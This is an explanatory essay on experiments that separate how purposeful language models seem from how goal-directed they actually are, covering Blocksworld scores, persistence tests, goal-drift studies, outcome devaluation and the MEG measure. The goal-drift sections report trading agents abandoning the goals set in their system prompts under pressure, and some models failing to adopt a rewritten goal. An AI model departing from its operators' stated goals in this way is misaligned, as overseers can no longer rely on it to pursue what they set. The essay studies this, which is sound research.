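# Experiments that separate perceived from actual goal-directedness in language models

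## What does it mean for perceived and actual goal-directedness to come apart?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its capabilities to bring about a particular outcome. Perceived goal-directedness is the degree to which human observers judge or expect a system to pursue an outcome. The two can differ for any system, and the way language models (programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) are trained gives a specific reason to suspect a gap. Companies train their chatbots on human approval, and people may approve of replies that sound purposeful, so training could make a model sound more purposeful without changing how goal-directed it is. Testing this takes an experiment that measures both quantities and can change one without changing the other.

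Suppose two systems are each given the job of merging twelve spreadsheets. The first is a chatbot. Its reply begins "I really want to help you finish this", but when the third file fails to open, it outputs an apology and some tips, then stops. The second is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it run programs and edit files. When a file fails to open, it prints the file name and an error code, then tries again. After four failures, it converts the file to a different format and completes the merge. Someone who saw only the first line of each transcript would probably think the chatbot was more goal-directed. By the definition above, the agent is more goal-directed, provided the chatbot could also have converted the file.

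Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they object to earlier work that equated it with success at the task. A model may build a poor tower of blocks because it is bad at measuring them, so failure shows a lack of goal-directedness only when the model was capable of doing better. Their score therefore compares what a model achieves with what it would have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. Most of the models they tested fell short by this standard. They could estimate a block's height from noisy readings when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger one.

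The agent's retries are an instance of persistence, the continued pursuit of a goal after obstacles, distractions, setbacks or competing requests. Everitt and colleagues test for it with a tower of fifteen blocks that collapses at a preset height, after which the model can give up or rebuild. They point out that language models sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating the same output, so a count of repeated actions cannot distinguish habit from deliberate effort. The agent's change of file format is stronger evidence of deliberate effort than the four attempts before it.

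### Where the impression comes from

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions, because a list of questions is also a plausible document. Preference tuning further trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. Often, people compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. A single choice can reward both solving the problem and sounding keen to solve it, and the training signal doesn't record which of these led to the choice.

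One product of this training is a persona style, the way a model presents itself (for example, through warmth, first-person speech or expressed feelings) as distinct from what it does. Persona style is full of agency cues, which are observable features, such as "I want" or a return to an earlier topic, from which people infer goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list coherence, self-reference, emotional expression and apparent responsiveness among the patterns that lead readers to perceive a mind behind text. They call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. Grammar may add to it. They observe that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb already presents the program as a speaker.

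Freire and colleagues distinguish the cues that designers put into a system from observers' interpretations of them, and they do not claim that every such interpretation is wrong. An agency cue can be good evidence of goal-directedness, as when systems that print "let me try another way" usually do try another way. The worry is cue decoupling, a weakening of the relation between agency cues and the goal-directedness they are taken to indicate. Training all systems to add "I really want to help" to every reply would have this effect, because the phrase could not help readers tell which systems will persist.

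Talking to a system for longer may not show whether it is actually goal-directed. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of agency fades quickly with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, but survives extended contact with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even where a model stays consistent, the consistency may only strengthen the illusion. For experiments, the reply seems right, because even a lasting impression has to be checked against a separate measurement.

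### Four combinations, two kinds of error

If perceived and actual goal-directedness can each be high or low, there are four cases.

| | Low actual goal-directedness | High actual goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived** | The eager chatbot that stops at the first unreadable file | A warm assistant that announces a plan and carries it past obstacles |
| **Low perceived** | A base model that continues the request as a document and drifts off the task | The terse agent that changes method until the merge is complete |

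Observers judge the warm assistant and the drifting base model correctly but misjudge the other two. Two errors are weak evidence, because any imperfect judge will misjudge some systems. The pattern of errors across many systems is more informative, and two patterns need separate treatment.

Ratings may be too high for every system. Freire and colleagues describe Justin Barrett's proposal that people have an overactive detector for agents that developed because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than missing a predator in a bush. Such a detector would raise all ratings. Suppose four systems deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for persistence, and people give them 5, 6, 7 and 8. Every rating is four points too high, but the most persistent system still gets the highest rating.

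Ratings may also rank the systems incorrectly. Suppose people give the same four systems 4, 2, 1 and 3. The average is now exactly right, but the least persistent system gets the highest rating, and the ratings are useless for choosing between systems. Subtracting a constant would correct the first set of ratings but not this one.

Perception researchers draw a similar distinction between response bias, a readiness to give a certain answer, and sensitivity, the ability to tell cases apart. Even specialists confuse the two. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) criticise a popular technique in which experimenters keep only the trials that participants rated as least visible and treat the stimuli in them as unseen. They show that participants can give these low ratings and still have considerable sensitivity to the stimuli.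 Likewise, an average score for how much purpose people see in chatbots measures how readily they ascribe goals, but not how well they tell cases apart.

The ranking error is also easier to demonstrate, because an experimenter only has to compare the order given by the ratings with the order given by behaviour. Showing that ratings are "too high" requires a common scale for impressions and behaviour, and nobody knows, for example, what rating out of seven a model should get for rebuilding a fallen tower three times.

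### Single and double dissociations

Researchers usually show that two measures reflect different things by finding a dissociation. In a single dissociation, a manipulation changes one measure but not the other. For example, rewriting a model's replies in a warmer style might raise ratings of its purposefulness without changing its persistence. In a double dissociation, a second manipulation has the reverse effect. This could be a planted goal, which an experimenter gives to some systems by prompt or training so that she knows which ones received it. If the planted goal raises persistence without changing ratings, the two results together form a double dissociation.

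Researchers have long used the method to study brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension.

Half of such a pattern is weak evidence. Jernigan, Gamst and colleagues (2003), in *More "mapping" in brain mapping*, note that damage may appear to affect one function more than another only because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, works out what the inference requires, and his argument carries over to language models with a change of letters. Let *g* stand for a system's goal-directedness and *s* for its style. Ratings *R* and a behavioural score *B* might each depend on both:

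$$R = R(g, s), \qquad B = B(g, s)$$

Suppose an experimenter makes the style warmer, and *R* rises while *B* stays the same. This refutes a sceptic who holds that ratings depend on *g* alone only if *g* also stayed the same, which the experimenter hasn't observed. If *B* is only weakly monotonic in *g*, meaning that it never falls when *g* rises but may stay level, the warmer style could have raised *g* without changing *B*. The refutation therefore requires *B* to change whenever *g* does, however slightly. Schmidt compares the ordinary, weakly monotonic case to an old barometer whose needle sticks until someone knocks on the glass, and adds that random error alone is enough to violate the stricter requirement.

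With chatbots, the behavioural measure could stay the same for mundane reasons. If a task is so hard that every model gives up after one attempt, there will be no retries before or after the change of style. A task so easy that every model finishes it has the same problem. A sensible precaution is to show first that the behavioural test responds to something, such as a planted goal. Schmidt also recommends varying the conditions over a range, because it is more convincing to see one measure hold steady across many conditions while the other changes markedly than to see a single null result.

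Jernigan and colleagues point out that in brain imaging, a spot with a test statistic of 3.5 may count as active and one with 3.0 as inactive, although the two don't differ significantly. Similarly, if style has a significant effect on ratings but not on persistence, that doesn't establish that it affects the two differently. To establish that, the experimenter has to test the difference between the two effects, expressed in comparable units.

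A double dissociation removes much of the worry about a stuck needle, because each measure has now moved at least once. It still isn't proof. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic single and double dissociations alike. An invented example shows how. Suppose that one underlying quantity, say general capability, drives both measures, and that systems come at three levels of it:

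| Capability | Rating out of 7 | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 7 | 0 |
| High | 7 | 5 |

Raising a system from low to middle on the underlying property changes only its rating, because the behavioural test can't detect differences at the low end. Raising it from middle to high changes only the number of retries, because the rating is already at the top of its scale. The result is a complete double dissociation, even though a single property drives both measures.

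Dunn and Kirsner propose looking instead for a "reversed association", which is any relation between the two measures that changes direction. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain that this requires one pair of conditions between which both measures rise and another pair between which one rises while the other falls. These two findings could not both occur if a single quantity drove both measures through functions that never change direction, because plotting one measure against the other would then give a curve that never changes direction either. The warm, persistent assistant and the drifting base model would be the pair in which both measures rise, and the eager chatbot and the terse agent would be the pair in which one rises while the other falls.

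Schmidt uses "double dissociation" for a similar pattern, in which a single manipulation moves the two measures in opposite directions. Preference tuning that raised ratings of goal-directedness but lowered persistence would qualify. The experimenter could then accept a measure that sometimes fails to respond to a change, as long as it never moves systematically in the wrong direction.

Even a reversed association doesn't establish that the underlying processes vary independently, as Kadlec and van Rooij show with a small counterexample. In it, two processes are linked by $p_2 = -p_1^2$, and performance on one task is their sum, $p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Performance on a second task rises steadily with $p_1$, so the two tasks show a reversed association even though neither process can vary without the other. Similarly, a reversed association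 between ratings and persistence would show that ratings respond to something besides goal-directedness, but not that style and goal-directedness vary independently in the models that companies train.

### A precedent with moving shapes

*The Wolfpack Effect* (Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, 2010), a perception study, showed people several dart-shaped figures that moved randomly about a screen while turning to keep their tips pointed at a moving disc. Observers had the impression that the darts were hunting the disc as a group. The experimenters knew that the darts were not pursuing it because they had programmed the motion themselves. In a comparison condition, the darts also moved randomly but pointed at right angles to the disc.

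The impression made people worse at detecting real pursuit elsewhere in the display, and when they steered the disc themselves, they kept away from the darts that faced it. In a follow-up, *Animacy & Action* (van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl, 2016), people did worse at an unrelated task, collecting dots of "food" with a cursor, when the darts turned towards the cursor. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2024) models such perception as a fast search for features of goal-directed movement combined with a slower selection process that infers intent. If that is roughly right, a feature that is quick to detect, like facing direction, could trigger an inference that the movement itself doesn't support.

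This is a single dissociation, but the problem of the sticking barometer does not apply, because the experimenters did not have to infer from a test that the darts weren't chasing anything. Observers also became worse at detecting real pursuit, so the effect looks more like a failure to tell cases apart than a uniform rise in ratings. The darts did keep their tips pointed at the disc, so a critic could credit them with the goal of facing it, but they did not have the goal people saw, which was catching it. A claim that observers are wrong about a goal therefore has to specify which outcome is in question.

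No one has written down the rule behind a language model's behaviour the way a programmer did for the darts, so experiments on chatbots have to measure or control actual goal-directedness. Three comparisons do this. The first compares a base model with its preference-tuned version to test whether tuning increases the impression of purpose more than it increases persistence. The second varies persona style while holding behaviour fixed, much as the darts turned while their motion stayed random. The third varies the planted goal while holding style fixed, so any difference observers notice has to come from what the system does.

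## How can a language model's pursuit of a goal be measured from its behaviour?

Success rate is a poor measure of goal pursuit because it also depends on ability. An experimenter who checked human ratings of purposefulness against success rates would largely be checking them against each model's ability.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that a model can have an ability without using it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) could read the relative values of an agent's possible actions from its internal activity, even when the agent preferred a worse action. The information needed for a better choice was present but did not reliably affect what the agent did.

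### A score that allows for ability

Everitt and colleagues turn their definition into a number by placing a model's result on a scale that runs from random action to full use of the model's own capabilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is the return, which is whatever the task rewards (such as the height of a tower), and $\mathbb{E}$ is its average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its capabilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the experimenter underestimated what the model could do.

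Running the model gives the actual return, and the random return is easy to simulate. $R_{\text{full}}$ is difficult to measure because nobody can observe a model using its full capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by choosing tasks that break into subtasks, testing the model on each subtask alone, and simulating what it would achieve on the larger task if it did each subtask as well as it did alone.

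The experiments take place in Blocksworld, a text environment where the model issues commands such as "measure" and "stack". Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. This mainly requires estimating heights, so the experimenters also test the model on height estimation alone and record its errors.

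Suppose there are five blocks with heights of 6.0, 6.6, 7.4, 8.5 and 9.0 cm. For each block, the simulation draws an error from the model's record and adds it to the true height. It then picks the two blocks that now look tallest and adds their true heights together. If the errors make the 7.4 cm block look like 8.7 cm, the 8.5 cm block look like 8.4 cm and the 9.0 cm block look like 9.1 cm, the simulation picks the wrong pair and gets a tower of 16.4 cm instead of the best possible 17.5 cm. Everitt and colleagues run 10,000 such simulations for each task and setting. The average height is what they would expect from a model that measured as carefully within the larger task as it did in the separate test.

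A random pair of these five blocks averages 15 cm. Now imagine two models with different abilities:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random pair | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Expected with full use of ability | 17.4 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Actually built, on average | 16.6 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Score | 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67 | 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 |

Model A builds a taller tower than model B but is less goal-directed. Perhaps model A is good at combining noisy readings but takes only one reading per block, while model B is bad at combining readings but does as well as its ability allows.

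The result depends heavily on the estimate of ability. If model B also took too few measurements in the separate test, and could have reached 17.4 cm, its score should have been 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5, which reverses the ranking. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task. They argue that if this were false, either all the models would have scored as fully goal-directed or the length of the conversation would have explained the shortfall, and neither happened. This shows that models use more of their ability on subtasks than on the larger tasks, but they might still not use all of it.

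The formula can also err in the other direction, counting poor planning as low goal-directedness if a model doesn't see how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The ratio is also unstable for very weak models. If a model using its full ability would build a tower of only 15.3 cm, an extra 1.5 mm raises its score by 0.5.

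### What the Blocksworld study found

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three blocks, 30 times with four, and 30 times with five. Besides Information Gathering, there were three larger tasks:

- In Cognitive Effort, the model knew the heights and had to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one was as tall as possible.
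- In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined Task was like Plan and Execute, but the model had to measure the blocks first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a suboptimal tower anyway.

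Taking fewer measurements isn't always a failing. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, remeasured the two that looked tallest until it had four readings of each, and built the best possible tower. It had no reason to keep measuring blocks that were clearly too short. But most models that measured less also failed to find the best arrangement, and the score depends on the tower, not the number of measurements.

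Models sometimes perform worse as a conversation gets longer, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the one for the larger task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The pattern from the invented example also appeared in the data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers when that was the whole task, but they were no better than other models at Plan and Execute, so they got lower scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but about as many as expected from their results on the separate tests, so their scores were very high.

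The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This makes it more reasonable to speak of how goal-directed a model is, and not only of how it did on one task, which matters for any comparison with human ratings. The evidence is limited, since all four tasks involve stacking blocks and share several subtasks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust property would ideally take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

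The researchers also tried to change the model's motivation through its instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the Information Gathering task, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed, but these effects show that the measure responds to changes in motivation.

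The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The study also left out models trained to reason at length, because they often made up the environment's replies. The method could be applied to current models, but the tasks would probably need to be harder. A model that can easily find the best of a few arrangements would score close to 1 even if it would not use its full ability on a difficult task.

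### Carrying on after setbacks

Persistence is simpler to measure because it doesn't require an estimate of $R_{\text{full}}$. In the falling-tower test, the models ranked in the same order as on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. Rebuilding a tower requires many different commands in the right order, so a model can't do it by repeating one output. However, a model that gives up may still be goal-directed, because it may have good reason to expect the tower to fall again.

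A second test of persistence is how long a model keeps measuring. Psychologists sometimes assess motivation by making people do more and more work for the same reward and seeing when they stop. Estimating a block's height is similar, because each extra measurement improves the estimate less than the one before. If a block is 8 cm tall, one reading has a typical error of 0.8 cm. Averaging several readings divides this error by the square root of the number of readings, so it falls to 0.4 cm after four readings, 0.2 cm after sixteen and 0.08 cm after a hundred. The number of readings a model takes before it answers indicates how much work it will do for a small gain.

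Repetition loops can inflate that number, because after a long run of identical commands the model may be most likely to produce the same command again. Everitt and colleagues saw this especially in weaker models, so they reported the median. If a model takes four readings in each of nine runs and loops for a hundred readings in the tenth, its mean of 13.6 makes it look diligent, but its median is still 4.

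The median is no longer useful once most runs are very long. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report an exploratory experiment on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told each model to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted its attempts before it gave up. To measure persistence separately from compliance, they excluded runs in which the model refused the request. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose the recipient, 68% of its runs reached the experiment's 300-turn limit, by which point it had tried to send the money about 149 times.

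The 149 attempts with a tool that never works might reflect strong pursuit of the goal, a loop, or a reasonable guess that the error was temporary, which the model then failed to revise. A more informative result is that every model tried harder for some recipients than for others. Because the model and the broken tool stayed the same, neither differences in ability nor a general tendency to repeat commands can explain this. However, some prompts might be more likely than others to cause a loop.

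Comparing a model with itself doesn't require estimating its full ability or counting its attempts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model does the same task twice, such as writing an essay or a translation, with a different consequence attached to success each time. Judges who don't know the consequences then decide which version is better. A model can't improve an essay by repeating itself, so loops shouldn't inflate this measure.

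For agents, a simple precaution is to use obstacles that repetition can't overcome, like the unreadable file in the spreadsheet example.

### Drift from an assigned goal

A model may also abandon a goal gradually rather than after a single setback. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as maximising profit, but none directly told it to change its goal.

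Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal when there is no pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share when there is. The drift score is the difference, with any movement in the right direction counted as zero:

$$D_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Comparing the agent with its own baseline again partly accounts for ability, since an agent that can't tell which stocks fit its goal will do badly in both conditions.

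All four models drifted. When the system prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further than the smaller ones. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and instructing it to ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal and then recognise when to return to its main one. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction, by checking whether the agent sold the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, sometimes failed to sell old stocks under the most difficult conditions. Measuring only new purchases would not have detected these failures.

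Newer models drift much less under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only the older GPT-4o mini showed more than trivial drift. Their system prompt was more explicit than the original study's, which may explain some of the improvement. But when a new model took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters of drifting, it often continued the drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally moved further from the goal after taking over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the trading experiments.

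One likely reason for the drift is that models copy patterns from the conversation so far. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's earlier turns with meaningless strings, and found that more of these examples led to more drift. They treat the result as suggestive because most of the correlations with the models' original drift scores were not statistically significant. They also found that distance from the instructions can't explain most of the drift, since drift was much lower for nearly every model when they put a long stretch of filler between the instructions and the decisions.

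If low drift comes from a model copying its own earlier actions, it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than it seems. An agent that buys green stocks in the first quarter and then repeats itself for 29 more will show very little drift. An experiment by Menon and colleagues demonstrates the problem. After the models had spent 15 quarters maximising profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Someone who knew only the original goal would have called these two models persistent. Menon and colleagues leave open whether the two models failed to detect the change or the earlier conversation outweighed it.

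### Stopping when the outcome loses its value

Animal researchers face the same problem, since a rat that keeps pressing a lever might want the food or might just be pressing out of habit. They separate the two with a test called outcome devaluation. *Predictive representations* (2024) lists such experiments, including Adams and Dickinson's 1981 work, among the key evidence that the brain has both goal-directed and habitual systems.

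In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, classically by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal feel ill (*Navigation through the complex world*, 2023). Finally, the rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn from the results. If it was pressing to get the food, it should stop. If the lever itself triggers the pressing, it should continue, as extensively trained animals often do.

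A devaluation test, which measures whether an agent stops when its goal becomes pointless, would complement the tests of persistence, which measure whether it carries on when the goal becomes difficult. An agent stuck in a loop would do well on persistence but badly on devaluation, and one that gives up at the first opportunity would do the reverse. Only an agent whose behaviour depends on the outcome should do well on both.

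Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, design a version of the rat experiment for AI agents but do not run it. The experimenters would reward an agent for responding to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make the reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent or by telling the agent about the change. As with the rat, the agent would get no feedback during the test. If long training produces habits, only the copy trained for longer should keep responding.

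It is hard to guess whether a language model would pass the test. Schulz and Scheuber mention one study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. An agent would need that knowledge to pass. They also note that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time. So if the copy with more training did stop responding, this might mean only that the training hadn't created a habit.

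Schulz and Scheuber point out that a language model, unlike a rat, has read about habits and about how people react when a reward becomes worthless, so it might produce the expected pattern by continuing a familiar kind of text. To check for this, they propose giving a description of the training history to a copy of the model that hasn't gone through the training. If that copy behaves in the same way, the result can't be attributed to the training. They also want to disable the link between cue and response inside the model, where it can be identified, because behaviour alone is consistent with too many explanations.

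Imitation is a serious problem for Schulz and Scheuber, who want to know whether a machine shares a psychological process with people. It matters less for measuring goal-directedness as defined here, which doesn't depend on how a system came to pursue an outcome. A model might still respond to devaluation only when the situation resembles a textbook experiment. Embedding the test in ordinary work, without stating that a reward has become worthless, would help to check this.

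Suppose an agent is merging spreadsheets so that an accountant can file a tax return, and it finds a message saying the accountant has already filed it. An agent whose goal is to get the return filed should stop, or at least ask whether to continue. But an agent whose goal is to merge the spreadsheets has no reason to stop, so carrying on wouldn't prove that it was acting from habit. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which outcome she is testing for and remove the value of that outcome. Removing the value of one possible outcome at a time might also reveal which one the agent is pursuing.

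Passing the test wouldn't show that an agent plans ahead, either. *Predictive representations* points out that an animal could pass without working through the consequences step by step, by storing a prediction of what usually follows an action and combining it with the outcome's new value. Experiments that change only the outcome's value can't distinguish these two methods.

### Goals that the prompt does not state

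In nearly all of these experiments, the goal comes from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may also have goals from its training, such as being helpful, keeping its answers short or finishing promptly, and that these can conflict with measuring a block many times. A model that measures a block only once could be consistently pursuing brevity. Its low score would be correct for the goal of building a tall tower, but wouldn't show that the model isn't goal-directed in general.

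The drift score also doesn't distinguish an agent that drifts aimlessly from one that gives up its assigned goal to follow a goal it learned in training. Arike and colleagues found that their emails were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Companies train their models to have these qualities, so an agent that drifts after such an email may be following a trained goal that the email made relevant.

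The bitcoin experiment goes a little further, because the instruction to send the money was the same for every recipient, so the differences in effort must have come from elsewhere. Betley and colleagues attribute them to the models' own values, though they caution that models may not pursue those values in other situations. To test a trained goal directly, an experimenter would need to know what the goal is, for example because she planted it, or have other evidence for it, such as a definition based on predicting behaviour or a reading of the model's internal activity.

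This limits which human judgments these measures can check. A Blocksworld score can test people's impression that a model is determined to build a tall tower. But it is no evidence for or against their impression that a chatbot wants to keep them talking, because no one put that goal in the prompt.

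## Is there a fact about a model's goals for human ratings to be checked against?

In nearly all the tests above, an experimenter chose a goal and scored behaviour against it. A sceptic could object that choosing the goal is itself an interpretation, and that someone else could interpret the same behaviour as pursuing a different goal. A gap between ratings and behaviour would then show only that the experimenter and the raters interpret the system differently.

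### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept part of this objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a hypothesis about a system's goal predicts its choices than random guessing does.

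Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and it goes that way 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. To score the mouse, the experimenter needs a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, without assuming that it never makes mistakes. For each level of success that a mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy (a rule that gives the probability of each choice) that is as random as possible while still reaching that level. In this example, such a policy picks the cheese side with probability

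$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

When β is 0, the choice is a coin toss, and when β is very large, the mouse almost always gets the cheese. Setting β to ln 2 gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this policy, minus their log-probability under a coin toss:

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

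The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q \in Q_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ln q(d_i \mid x_i) - \ln (1/k_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the system's policy, *U* is the utility function that represents the goal, and $Q_U$ is the set of maximally random policies, one or more for each level of success. The sum runs over the system's *n* decisions. For decision *i*, $d_i$ is the option the system chooses, $x_i$ is the information the choice depends on, and $k_i$ is the number of options.

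The formula adds up the evidence from each decision, so ten separate choices like the mouse's would score 1.9, and scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would fix this. Unlike the capability-adjusted score from Blocksworld, MEG doesn't adjust for ability, so a mouse with poor eyesight would score low however hard it tried.

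The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If the goal can be any function of the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. A language model would count as perfectly directed towards producing whatever text it produces. If the system pursues a goal the experimenter didn't consider, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, and they warn that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking.

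### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse looking for cheese where there is none. Every route is equally good, so the mouse behaves no differently from one that is wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their goal-directedness score is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome in question. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this matters only to someone who reads zero as "no goal" instead of "no evidence".

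Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it moves. They say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model its situation, because its choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But for a fixed utility function, the formula gives zero either way, because a prediction based on utility can't make one direction more likely than the other when both have the same utility. An experimenter can avoid both problems by making sure that the system's choices affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard describe problems of this kind as technical and easy to address.

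Deciding how specifically to describe a goal is a harder problem. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might even want to stop another mouse from eating the cheese. Adding a condition makes any description of a goal more specific, and the observed behaviour may fit both versions.

MacDermott and colleagues computed goal-directedness scores for agents that moved optimally around a small grid to reach a target region, which they widened from one square to four. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they searched for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the goal that best explained its behaviour was to reach only those squares, which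 is narrower than the goal it had actually been optimal for.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last mouse example adds a second mouse. Both can smell the cheese, and each one's best move depends on what the other does. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a bad nose, and that depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow such loops. Game theory offers ways around them, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and usually requires strong assumptions, such as that each mouse knows what the other knows. The problem is relevant to chatbots because a user and a chatbot keep influencing each other's next message. Still, a quantity can exist even if it is too hard to compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence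 of its absence.

Their main conclusion therefore depends more on Dennett's view that ascribing a goal is justified whenever it predicts well than on these puzzles. On this view, two different ascriptions can both be justified, each in its own context, and a score describes how well a system fits a particular way of modelling it rather than an underlying property of the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", which includes a boundary around the system and a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a principle, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° would count as having that goal. The boundary matters for chatbots too. If a script restarts a language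 model after every error, the model and script together are persistent, but the model alone may not be.

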